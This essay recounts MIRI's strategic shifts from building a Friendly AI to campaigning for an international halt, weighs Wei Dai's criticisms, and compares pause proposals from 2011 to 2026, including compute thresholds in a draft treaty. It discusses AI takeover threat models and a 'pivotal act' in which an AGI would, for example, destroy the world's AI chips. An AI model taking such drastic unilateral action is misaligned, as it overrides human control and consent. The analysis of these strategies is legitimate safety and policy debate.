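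Muehlhauser also had his own reasons for moving from strategy to technical research at the beginning of 2013. In the same conversation, he said that nobody else was going to start the technical work and that he expected some strategic insights to come only from doing it. In his post on enhancement, he also warned that Yudkowsky disagreed with parts of it. Yudkowsky's rejection of enhancement in his chapter on global risk had been so hesitant that one commenter in 2025 thought he considered enhancement good and just happened to be working on something else.

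The same commenter offered another explanation. In several recent conversations, people had responded to the idea of funding enhancement by asking whether MIRI wasn't already doing it. This is first-hand testimony of the misunderstanding, but the conversations took place years later, so they may explain why the neglect continued better than how it began.

Someone else blamed the unpopularity of eugenics. Embryo selection, they said, "makes your grandma gasp and frown", brings no quick benefit to those who develop it, and has no exciting moment of success. These drawbacks could well have put off donors and politicians. They are a less convincing explanation for the response on LessWrong, where readers had calmly discussed thousands of cloned von Neumanns and embryo selection as an employee benefit.

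The best-documented explanation is that no organisation took responsibility for the proposal. Later in 2012, Wei Dai asked why the institute and LessWrong had produced so few good strategists. Muehlhauser replied that much of the institute's strategic thinking existed only as notes and half-finished models. Salamon had left to launch another organisation, Shulman was on unpaid leave, and Muehlhauser had put his own series aside for other priorities.

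He was also reluctant to appeal for more strategists. When he did, he said, people who had thought about the subject for a month and read fewer than 100 pages flooded him with offers. Before judging whether a strategist would be useful, he wanted them to read 500 pages and talk regularly with the staff for months, whereas mathematicians could prove themselves quickly. This gave the institute a practical reason to recruit for the Friendly AI programme rather than its alternatives.

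Some interest in enhancement remained. *Intelligence Amplification Interview* (Grace, 2014) summarised the writer Gwern Branwen's views on it as an altruistic cause. But the 2025 commenter who had encountered the misunderstanding about MIRI recalled that almost nobody worked seriously on enhancement between 2011 and 2021. Deference to Yudkowsky may help explain why nobody founded an organisation for it, though if Shovelain's two dozen readers agreed with him, as he reported, they had not needed Yudkowsky's approval to agree.

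## MIRI's move from building to calling for a halt, and whether the first plan could have been judged wrong earlier

While hardly anyone worked on human enhancement, the Singularity Institute, renamed MIRI in early 2013, kept trying to solve the safety problem directly. It changed its strategy several times, each time for different reasons, before announcing in January 2024 that its first priority was an international halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI.

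### From outreach to mathematics

MIRI (2013) announced a strategy for that year of doing less public outreach and concentrating on the mathematics of Friendly AI. It doubted that more outreach would achieve much, and groups at Oxford and Cambridge, whose prestige MIRI could not match, had begun to publicise the subject. It considered strategic research valuable but hard to buy, much as Muehlhauser had told Wei Dai the year before.

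Mathematics was cheaper, and it was easier to get academics interested in it. MIRI expected a workshop to cost about $5,000, and its first workshop had produced a new probabilistic logic with only four participants. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, commented on a draft of a recent result within hours of MIRI posting it.

MIRI separated maths problems from philosophy problems, such as how to extrapolate human values, which nobody could yet state precisely. One of the maths problems, the "Löbian obstacle", concerned an AI that adopts a new version of its program only if it can prove the new version safe. The new version will also act on proofs, so the old one has to trust that whatever the new one proves is true. But the logician Martin Löb had shown that a formal system that can prove "if I can prove this statement, it is true" can already prove the statement itself. A consistent AI therefore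 cannot have blanket trust in a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does, and each generation might have to use a weaker system than the last. Hibbard had raised a closely related problem in 2005, when he cited Gödel's theorem against the institute's plan to prove that an AI's goals would never change.

MIRI hoped that the philosophy problems would become maths problems in time. It chose mathematics because a small non-profit could afford it and academics would notice it. It cited no new evidence about how hard Friendly AI was or how long people had to build it. The choice also meant cutting back on outreach, which a campaign for a halt would have needed.

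Muehlhauser was less sure than Yudkowsky that MIRI should build the AI itself. According to MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), the two had compromised that year on a mission statement that committed MIRI only to ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact.

Yudkowsky explained why he expected so little from everyone else in the October 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy published. He said he would have been much more optimistic if he expected a series of AI disasters that grew gradually enough for people to plot them on a chart, but he expected a sudden jump. When the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt said that people had an incentive to learn how to give AIs the right goals, Yudkowsky asked who was working on it, and predicted that there would still be nobody in thirty years. About ten years later, MIRI was writing about an "AI alignment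 field" outside MIRI, although it thought that most of the field avoided the hardest problems. Yudkowsky had underestimated how many people would work on the problem, and his plan depended on the assumption that civilisation would not deal with it.

In the same conversation, Muehlhauser said that many approaches would be open to them if they could convince the whole world to stop building AI. Yudkowsky thought people could do almost anything in 200 years. Both therefore accepted that a long halt would make the problem far easier, but neither suggested trying to get one.

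### A limited AI to end the danger

By April 2017, MIRI's senior staff had concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was probably closer than they had thought. One reason given in MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) was that AI research had become visibly more exciting and better funded, which would draw in more talented people.

At the end of that year, MIRI (2017) published a plan with its appeal for donations. MIRI worked backwards from a good long-run future, asking at each step what would most likely have brought it about, much as Wei Dai had done in 2011. It argued that humanity should not settle its permanent future in a hurry, and so would need a stable period in which people could improve their judgement and solve the full alignment problem. Before that, somebody would have to end what MIRI called the acute risk period, when someone might build a fatal AGI.

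MIRI thought this would take a powerful technology, and it expected AGI to arrive before any other that would be sufficient. Developers would therefore have to build a "minimal aligned AGI", able to carry out a small set of scientific and engineering tasks and as little else as possible, because every extra ability would make alignment harder. They would need trustworthy leaders, good security and enough of a lead over their rivals to spend time on safety. They would also have to understand in detail how their system solved problems, so leading researchers would have to choose understandable designs from the start.

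The 2017 plan called for a "task AI" that does a particular job for its operators. This was more modest than the "sovereign" Yudkowsky had first wanted, an AI that acts for humanity on its own judgement, for which coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) was meant. One participant in the 2025 discussion of *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* believed that MIRI had switched deliberately in about 2016. Yudkowsky had described something similar in October 2013. He said builders unsure of their design might weaken it and keep people involved, and should use its abilities only to get out of that precarious state.

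MIRI's stable period was a pause in which everyone would stop building dangerous AI until wiser people were ready, which is close to what Wei Dai had wanted in 2011. But MIRI expected to need an AGI to secure the pause, where others would have relied on governments. People would therefore have to solve a smaller but still very hard version of the alignment problem before the pause could give them time to solve the full problem.

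MIRI said that no existing project met its conditions, and it gave no probabilities. It described what would most likely explain a success if one occurred, without claiming that success was likely. If the plan has six steps after the stable period, and each has a 70 per cent chance of working given that the earlier ones worked, the whole plan has about a 12 per cent chance.

MIRI described its role as doing research and sharing the results with developers. It set out to hire about ten new researchers, mostly software engineers, and looked for a way to build AI without gradient descent, in which a program makes many small changes to the numbers inside a system to gradually reduce its errors. Nearly all modern AI learns this way, and the result works without anyone having designed or understood its inner steps. In 2018, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*,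 MIRI began keeping much of its research confidential by default to prevent misuse.

### The research fails

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, then the executive director, wrote that the research he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. They were also moving too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. MIRI spent a little over $7.4 million that year, nearly four times its 2017 spending, so lack of money is a poor explanation for the failure.

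MIRI's failure is only weak evidence that alignment can't be solved in time, because ambitious research often fails even when a problem can be solved. Suppose alignment had a 50 per cent chance of being solvable in time, and an effort like MIRI's would fail 80 per cent of the time even if it was. The failure then lowers the chance to 44 per cent. MIRI's leaders were also pessimistic about most proposals from other groups, and must have relied heavily on that judgement too.

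In 2020, MIRI looked for a more promising technical plan rather than calling for a halt. A big research push had come to almost nothing, but an employee, speaking personally in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, still called it "absolutely the right bet". The employee dated the push to 2020 and 2021 but probably meant the same effort. A reasonable bet can still lose, so the outcome alone cannot show whether MIRI should have made it.

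In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky (2022) still rejected joint restraint as a solution. He argued that the chips that run AI were everywhere and that researchers kept improving and publishing their methods. Two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. If the powerful developers all held back, that "just delays this time limit - it does not lift it". He had made the same argument about defectors in his chapter on global risk, but here he conceded that restraint would gain some time. A commenter objected that he had refuted only one bad plan. The objection is fair, because a delay is useful to anyone who has a plan for using the time, such as raising a generation of more capable researchers.

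His alternative was a "pivotal act", a single difficult action that would stop anyone from building further AGIs. The *Summary of “AGI Ruin”* explains that preventing further AGIs might take a lot of coordination, which an AGI would probably be intelligent enough to achieve. One example of a pivotal act MIRI staff discussed was destroying the world's AI chips. In 2022, MIRI's leaders still had more hope in a technical solution than in politics, though they had little in either.

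### An international halt

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced in a January 2024 strategy update that MIRI was putting policy and communications ahead of research. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them out of the hands of malicious or careless users. If governments would not agree, they could at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) said that the halt would have to last "a very long time".

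Bourgon gave MIRI's reasons for losing hope in a technical solution and gaining some in politics. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, had impressed some of the staff more than they expected and made them think that building a fatal AGI might take few or no new ideas. In a poll in the autumn of 2023, the median estimate among MIRI's researchers was nine years until AGI. Meanwhile, the public and politicians had reacted more reasonably than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs was the magazine's most visited page for a week. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking those present how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday.

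The political evidence was partly new, since ChatGPT gave people something to react to. But MIRI had cut back its outreach in 2013 and had since aimed it mostly at technical people, so it had not tested how others would respond. It is hard to say how much the public had changed and how much MIRI was learning about views people already held.

Bourgon wrote that policy, MIRI's new plan, seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to. By the standard Yudkowsky had set in 2004, being better than the other plans was not enough. But it is a better reason to run a campaign than to build an AI, because a failed campaign for a halt leaves the world roughly where it was, while a superintelligence that falls slightly short can kill everyone.

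According to a footnote, MIRI's leaders had moved even closer to Wei Dai's position. Soares and Yudkowsky now believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment "at its current level of cognitive ability". They thought people should first enhance themselves, for instance through uploading, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. Soares also argued that regulators might find it hard to tell when AI had become safe enough for development to resume, but would find it easier to recognise success in enhancing humans. Not everyone at MIRI shared their view, and MIRI kept funding alignment research. In another footnote, Lisa Thiergart disagreed with the new priorities, arguing that MIRI would achieve more in the longer run through technical research that could persuade laboratories and governments' scientific advisers.

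### What was wrong with the plan even if alignment was easy

Wei Dai thinks people could have rejected MIRI's plan to build a Friendly AI long before 2020. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, he expected its defenders to say that nobody in 2013 could have known how hard alignment was, so it was worth trying in case it turned out to be easy. If there is a 10 per cent chance that alignment is easy, and a team would certainly succeed in that case, trying adds ten percentage points to humanity's chance of survival, which is a large gain if the alternative is almost certain death.

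He gave five reasons why the plan was bad anyway. Four would make success less likely or less acceptable even if alignment were easy: the plan relied on untested moral philosophy, a small team would miss dangers, the team would acquire enormous power, and the public had not agreed to the plan. The fifth was that the attempt encouraged rivals, which harmed everyone whether or not MIRI succeeded.

MIRI changed course because alignment looked too hard to solve in time and a halt looked more feasible than before, not because of any of these points. If a company announced that it had solved alignment, much of MIRI's stated case for a halt would depend on showing that the company was wrong. Wei Dai wanted arguments that would still apply in that case, and he thought people had neglected them partly because MIRI and its supporters had spent years arguing against them.

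### Untested moral philosophy

Wei Dai accused MIRI of "rolling their own metaethics", a mistake similar to programmers writing their own encryption. Programmers have a rule against that, since a method can look secure to its inventor only because the inventor cannot see how to break it. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) assumed that what is good for people is whatever they would want after enough learning and reflection. If that is false, an AI could follow the procedure perfectly and still bring about the wrong future.

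He objected to solving such questions against a deadline and building the answers into an AI while most professional philosophers thought those answers mistaken, though he did not object to Yudkowsky writing about the questions.

A commenter questioned this deference to philosophers, arguing that most people believe in God, so anyone who wants the truth has to be willing to reject popular beliefs. Academic philosophy might reward its members for the wrong things, and somebody outside it might reach the right answer and convince a smaller group of careful people. The commenter then noticed a weakness in this argument. Being confident that almost everyone is wrong about something is different from being confident that you have found the right answer, which a team launching a superintelligence would need.

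In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky expected the philosophical part, specifying how the AI should arrive at its goals, to be about 10 per cent of the work. The other 90 per cent would be making sure that the specification still worked while the AI improved itself. But if the specification is wrong, doing the rest well makes the mistake permanent.

### Dangers a small team would miss

Wei Dai introduced the term "illegible safety problem" for a danger that the people deciding whether to launch a system cannot readily see or understand. If a chatbot explains how to make a bomb, its makers can see the problem and will probably fix it before release. But a system based on a subtly wrong theory of what people want may pass every test its makers can think of, and they would then release it with the problem still there.

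Solving the visible problems can therefore make a launch more likely without making it safe, and a small team is likely to miss some of the hidden ones. Suppose a design has ten fatal flaws and a team has a 90 per cent chance of noticing each one. The team will find all ten only 35 per cent of the time. If thousands of outside experts raise the chance of noticing each flaw to 99 per cent, they will find all ten about 90 per cent of the time. With a 35 per cent chance of finding every flaw, the plan's apparent gain of ten percentage points shrinks to three and a half.

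Wei Dai added that even a team that had found everything could not know that it had. He concluded that the plan was pointless if the team was cautious enough never to launch, and reckless otherwise.

He supported this with the comparison to cryptography that he had already used against the institute in 2013. A proof that an encryption system is secure typically shows that anyone who could break it using certain specified powers could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is extremely hard. The proof does not cover an attacker with other powers, such as measuring how long the computer takes to decrypt each message, so a system with a correct proof can still be insecure. Such gaps had gone unnoticed for years even in widely used systems whose proofs anyone could check. Friendly AI is harder and less well understood, and a team that relied on speed and secrecy would have far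 less outside checking.

His standard was scrutiny by thousands of excellent researchers over years or decades, organised to counteract human biases. He modelled it on the public process that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses to choose encryption standards.

A commenter replied that this argument would also rule out trusting cryptography. People do build systems that are probably secure, if they work carefully and say which attacks the guarantee covers. Many amateurs are overconfident about their own encryption, but this does not show that an expert can never know when a system is secure.

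That is a good answer to the claim that justified confidence is impossible, but Wei Dai claimed only that a small, secretive team could not reach it. The example of cryptography supports him, because cryptographers gained their confidence through public attempts to break one another's work. They can also replace a broken system, but the makers of a faulty superintelligence could not.

Wei Dai's claim that such a team must be either pointless or reckless is less convincing. A team that never launches may still discover something others can use, or show that the problem is harder than people thought. It could also work in private at first, then let outsiders check its design before deciding anything. Wei Dai thought competition would leave no time for that, so his conclusion depends on the race as well as on the size of the team.

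Wei Dai was most worried about Yudkowsky himself, who had said that he would not flinch from trying to solve all the philosophical problems alone. Wei Dai had asked him at the time how the others would catch his mistakes if he was the only philosopher on the team. Wei Dai now thought it lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas had been nowhere near working, because a near success by MIRI might well have destroyed the world.

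### Power and consent

If the plan had worked, a few people would at some point have had the power to change or destroy the world. How long they kept it would depend on the kind of AI. The makers of a sovereign would be tempted to misuse that power mainly while building it, because afterwards it would no longer take their orders, while the operators of a task AI would be tempted for as long as they used it. The 2017 plan was technically more modest than CEV but more dangerous in this respect.

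MIRI included trustworthy command and a commitment to the common good in its list of conditions, but did not explain in that plan how outsiders could check either one. A participant in the 2025 thread said they would want the plan to go ahead if somebody had a real solution, had checked it several times and had worked out its governance by "a sane and moral process". Wei Dai asked what this process was and whether anyone had written it down, but nobody in the thread produced one.

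He also argued that most of the world would not have trusted MIRI, or any similar group, if people had known what it intended. Hibbard made much the same objection in 2003. Wei Dai connected this objection to the recent Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories say that nobody should build a superintelligence without strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe.

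The participant who had asked for a sane and moral process had signed that statement. They said that nobody should build AGI, but that if somebody was going to anyway, it might be right to build a safe one first. Wei Dai replied that he would have been more forgiving if MIRI had said nobody should build AGI while it pursued its plan, but he could not remember it doing so. Even then, he would not accept the whole position, because people tend to see themselves as careful and others as reckless.

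The objection about consent depends least on technical facts. Even if alignment had been easy and MIRI had been certain of success, the plan would have let a few people decide everyone's future without asking them. Whether that would have been wrong depends on what would have happened otherwise, since people about to die might reasonably want a rescue they never voted for.

### Compared with what?

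Steven Byrnes took up that question in the same thread, writing that he had understood the case for MIRI's plan to be that it was very bad but every other plan was worse. To answer that case, a critic has to compare the plan with another one. Listing its faults is not enough, because everyone already knew it had faults.

He also argued that the first four problems would affect any project. If an international laboratory built the first superintelligence, its process would look better, but it too would have to rely on disputed philosophy and would miss hidden dangers. Some of its staff would have the chance to seize power, and it would risk the lives of people who had not agreed. If it waited for the whole world's consent, somebody else would build one first. He expected the laboratory's outcome to be no better than if MIRI had built superintelligence in 2010, and probably much worse.

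This reply is strong if somebody is bound to build a superintelligence soon, but Wei Dai's alternative was his 2011 plan, under which nobody would build one yet. Byrnes recognised that the comparison then depends on whether a halt is feasible. As he understood Yudkowsky's current view, a halt would gain perhaps one or two decades at most, and people would still need another plan afterwards.

Nobody can know whether a delay was feasible in 2013. Campaigners would have had far fewer companies to persuade and much less money against them, but no ChatGPT to show to politicians. MIRI could have justified asking for a delay without being sure it would work, as long as it thought asking was a better use of some of its effort than what it was doing. Its plan for 2013 did not discuss this option.

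Other participants defended Yudkowsky's judgement. One agreed that enhancement now looked like a much better bet and gave Wei Dai some credit for saying so early, but did not think Yudkowsky should lose much credit, because he had been openly unsure about enhancement in his chapter on global risk. Another pointed out that a person can work seriously on only one or two things. This commenter was working on projects that would take decades to pay off, without being at all confident that there were decades left.

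This clears Yudkowsky of some of the overconfidence Wei Dai saw in him, though not of his confidence about philosophy. It is a weaker defence of MIRI, because a single researcher has to choose one strategy, while an organisation with several staff and donors can pursue more than one, and a community can do so even more easily. If MIRI's leaders thought the other strategy had a substantial chance of being right, they had reason to want somebody to pursue it.

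### Whether the plan encouraged DeepMind and OpenAI

Wei Dai's fifth argument was that the plan "predictably inspired others", including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race. If he is right, the plan helped create the competitors that made it urgent to build a safe AI first.

His evidence concerns DeepMind. According to an article he linked to, Shane Legg first encountered the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000. Yudkowsky later introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel, and Legg co-founded the company in 2010. Wei Dai had not been able to find out why Yudkowsky made the introduction.

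If the article is accurate, Yudkowsky did help DeepMind get started, but neither event shows that his plan to build a Friendly AI was the cause. He gave the talk when he still wanted to hasten the Singularity, and he could have made or declined to make the introduction whatever MIRI was planning to build. Byrnes made this distinction in his reply. He also doubted that Demis Hassabis, another founder, had started DeepMind because he expected MIRI to succeed and wanted to beat it. Because DeepMind took a completely different technical approach, Byrnes guessed that Hassabis expected MIRI to fail to build anything powerful.

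Legg's comments from 2008 support that guess. He could hardly have been racing against a project he expected to have no effect on the future. He also wanted to make the first powerful AI as safe as possible, whoever built it, so he may well have taken the warnings as a reason to take part.

Wei Dai gave no evidence in the case of OpenAI. When another commenter asked for examples of MIRI's plan causing someone to join the race, nobody in the thread gave one.

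Talking about superintelligence and introducing people to investors is therefore a more plausible cause than planning to build a superintelligence. This makes the argument less useful to Wei Dai, because a campaign for a pause, like the publicity he had recommended in 2004, also has to tell people how powerful AI could become. The plan to build could still have had an indirect effect if raising money for one AI project attracted donors who later funded others, but showing this would take evidence about particular donors.

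He also claimed that the plan made it very hard for people who wanted a pause to get attention and resources. One researcher's account in the thread gives this some support. The researcher had read nearly all of Yudkowsky's writing by about 2011 and moved to the San Francisco area in 2015 to join the field. At the time, they believed that AI research was speeding up and nobody could stop it, so the only thing left was to work out the theory for a minimal AGI that could shut down everyone else's AI research. Looking back, they saw many flaws in this view and could not say why they had held it.

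## Pause proposals since 2023 compared with the early argument

The first large public call for a pause came in March 2023, less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which more than 31,000 people have signed. The letter called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, strict enough that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research could continue and that companies could keep selling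 their existing products.

In *Pausing AI developments isn't enough* (2023), published in *Time*, Yudkowsky answered that six months was far too short. He wrote that it had taken more than sixty years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and that making a superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. He also wanted governments to track every AI chip sold and be willing to destroy "a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

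Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum argued about airstrikes on rogue data centres. One mentioned Israel's attacks on a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007, neither of which started a war. Another replied that both times a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons. The precedents are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the data centre were in China or the United States.

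In the autumn of 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter text, the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement had over 50,000 signatories when the Center for AI Safety covered it in *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, and the institute later counted more than 134,000.

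MIRI's technical governance team went into far more detail. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. They admitted that no government was ready to sign it and offered it as a goal to work towards. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the two countries might begin by promising not to use AI for acts like cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then share information about their most capable systems, and only later negotiate limits on training.

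The latest proposal was a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers published on 28 July 2026, as reported in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324 signatories, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in Fortune (2026). They did not ask anyone to stop or pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out.

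| Proposal | Grounds | Who stops | What they stop | How long | What ends it | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei Dai's 2011 post, *Some thoughts on singularity strategies* | People are probably not intelligent enough to build a Friendly AI | Unspecified | "All significant AI efforts" | Decades, by implication | A generation of adult genius researchers | None proposed |
| Future of Life Institute, 2023 letter | A race to build systems that nobody can understand or reliably control | All AI laboratories | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | No stated test, but shared safety rules are the purpose | Public, verifiable agreement, or a government moratorium |
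| Yudkowsky, *Pausing AI developments isn't enough* | Safety may take decades, and the first failure kills everyone | Everyone, including armed forces | Large training runs and large clusters of AI chips | Indefinitely | No stated test | Chip tracking, treaties, force |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 statement | No scientific agreement on safety, and no public mandate | Unspecified | Development of superintelligence | Until both conditions hold | Scientific consensus and public support | None specified |
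| Scher and colleagues | Alignment research is immature, and even a 10 per cent risk of extinction is too high | The US and China, then other countries | Large training runs and research that leads towards superintelligence | Potentially decades | Perhaps a long record of solving alignment problems, and agreement that the methods work | Chip monitoring, inspections, sanctions, force as a last resort |
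| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | AI development may need slowing, and nobody has the means to do it | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | Not applicable | Not applicable | The means of enforcement are what the signatories want governments to develop |

### Too hard or too fast

Yudkowsky's reason in 2023 was still that alignment is hard. In a passage that Futurism quoted, he wrote that people could in principle survive creating something much smarter than themselves, but that it would take "precision and preparation and new scientific insights". Wei Dai had said in 2011 that people were probably not intelligent enough to solve the problem. Missing insights are a different obstacle, because ordinary scientists can supply them given enough time, as Wei Dai's critics on LessWrong had told him. By January 2024 Yudkowsky had moved closer to Wei Dai's view, and thought people should enhance themselves before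 trying to solve alignment.

Scher and colleagues argue from a much weaker premise than Wei Dai's. They think developers are not on course to solve alignment in time, but they argue that a government should agree to a halt even if it puts the chance of extinction at only 10 per cent, because regulators of nuclear power and other industries act on risks hundreds of times smaller. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more. Wei Dai needed his readers to share an intuition about how intelligent a researcher has to be, but a politician can accept the newer argument without any opinion on that question.

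The company employees were more worried about speed. According to Fortune, one of their main concerns was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Good described this idea in 1965, and the employees expect to see it happen in their own work. They wrote that society may need the "option to buy time" to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight (quoted on Reece's blog, 2026).

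Slowing AI development solves the problem if development is simply too fast for the people overseeing it. But if the people now alive cannot make a superintelligence safe at any speed, slowing down only postpones the failure unless something else improves in the meantime. In Wei Dai's plan, that improvement was human enhancement. The later proposals mostly rely on more safety research and better institutions, and none of the five includes enhancement as a reason for slowing down. MIRI's leaders favour enhancement, but even MIRI's treaty does not include it among the suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions.

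There may be a political reason for that. Scher and colleagues hoped to attract governments that worry about unemployment, war or the misuse of AI and have no view on alignment. Many of those governments would reject a treaty that also required countries to breed or engineer geniuses. But a pause with no plan for making researchers more capable depends on ordinary researchers solving alignment before the pause breaks down, and Wei Dai doubted they could solve it at all.

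Some of the proposals would at least leave room for enhancement. Yudkowsky wrote that if he had complete freedom to write the law, he might exempt AIs trained only to solve problems in biology and biotechnology, provided they could not talk or plan. The draft treaty permits narrow systems for medical diagnosis and scientific discovery. These exemptions partly answer the 2011 commenter's objection that Wei Dai's delay would also hold up useful tools, though someone would still have to check that an exempt system was narrow.

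### Computing power as the point of control

Wei Dai and the LessWrong commenters who discussed bans in 2010 could not say how anyone would recognise forbidden research. The newer proposals use computing power as the test. Training a modern AI takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and inspectors can estimate the total from the number of chips and how long they ran. Yudkowsky told Hibbard in 2003 that the largest computers were the most dangerous, but he did not propose a limit on them until 2023.

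Under the draft treaty, anyone could train an AI with fewer than 10²² operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would need approval, and inspectors would monitor the training. Training above 10²⁴ would be illegal. That limit is less than a tenth of what GPT-4 took, which MIRI puts at more than 10²⁵ operations. MIRI also notes that developers had trained about thirty models on that scale by 2025.

Owners would also have to move any group of chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100s into a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, so sixteen running nonstop would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A faster secret project would need more chips. Nearly all such chips depend on a few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines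 TSMC uses, so governments could start by watching a handful of factories.

But the same limit on computing power becomes less effective every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods reduce the operations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take

10²⁴ / 3ⁿ

after *n* years, which falls to 10²² in a little over four years. By then people could train it without telling anybody. In about two and a half years, a single H100 could do what sixteen do now.

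The treaty would therefore also restrict research into better training methods and better chips. Its drafters call research bans "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative, because without one governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research, few enough for governments to interview them and protect those who report violations. One of the LessWrong commenters who defended a ban in 2010 made a similar point about researchers who worked openly.

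That part of the plan is the most likely to fail. Inspectors can count chips, but a new training method may begin as one person's idea. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was one of the advances in the estimate, and it reduced the operations needed by a factor of about seven in a single step. A similar unexpected advance could make the treaty's limits too loose before anyone could change them. A ban can rely on measuring computing power for the first few years, but after that it depends on scientists not discovering more efficient training methods or not using them.

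### Consent and company promises

The 2025 statement made public support a condition for building superintelligence, so a company that proved it could build one safely would still have to wait until the public agreed. Hibbard had raised the question of consent in 2003, and Wei Dai used the statement in 2025 to criticise MIRI's old plan. Wei Dai's own 2011 post had not asked for the public's agreement to either the delay or the eventual Friendly AI.

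The statement does not specify whose support counts or how to measure it. Under the draft treaty, an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would make the important decisions unanimously. Scher and colleagues defend this as reflecting where power lies. Most of the world's people would have no more say than they had in MIRI's earlier plans, although wrongly keeping a ban is easier to reverse than wrongly launching a superintelligence.

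Support for a slowdown from AI developers is also new. In 2010 Goertzel took advice to stop as an accusation of murder, and in 2012 Wang saw no evidence that could justify asking researchers to slow down. Some of the most senior people in the industry now say publicly that they may need to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that they agreed no laboratory could risk slowing down alone.

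In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by carrying on whatever the other side does, though both would be better off if both stopped. A company in this position would keep racing even if it knew its rivals had quit, so tools for checking on them are useless without penalties. A company whose leaders believe that the race could kill them would gladly stop if it could be sure that the others had, so it mainly needs reliable information about them. The request for tools in "Pacing the Frontier" makes more sense if most of the companies are of the second kind.

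Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China stopped too, but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Wei Dai's plan needed decades, so persuading the leading laboratories would have been only a small part of the work.

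Companies had also begun to promise conditional pauses. In *We're not ready*, Karnofsky wrote that he had spent months helping to get "responsible scaling policies" adopted. Under these policies, a developer commits to having particular safeguards in place before it builds or releases a system with particular dangerous abilities. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Supporters argue that such promises provoke less opposition than an immediate halt because nobody has to give up anything they are already doing. However, the promises only work if testing detects the danger in time.

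Governments had already made companies hold back finished products. Fortune reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials found that it had abilities similar to those that had prompted the restrictions on Anthropic. Both measures were responses to what the models could do, and both concerned who could use them. The proposals in the table mostly concern a developer's earlier decision to train a more capable model.

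These cases count against the old claim that no government could ever interfere with a leading AI project. They are weak evidence that a government could keep up a long halt, because a company loses far less when a product is unavailable for a few weeks than when it can't release a better one for decades.

### Whether safety research needs capable models

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would do harm even if governments managed to impose one. Belrose thinks people get complicated things right through trial and error, so a pause at the level of GPT-4 would leave safety researchers testing their ideas on models they could already align "pretty well", and they would learn little about stronger ones.

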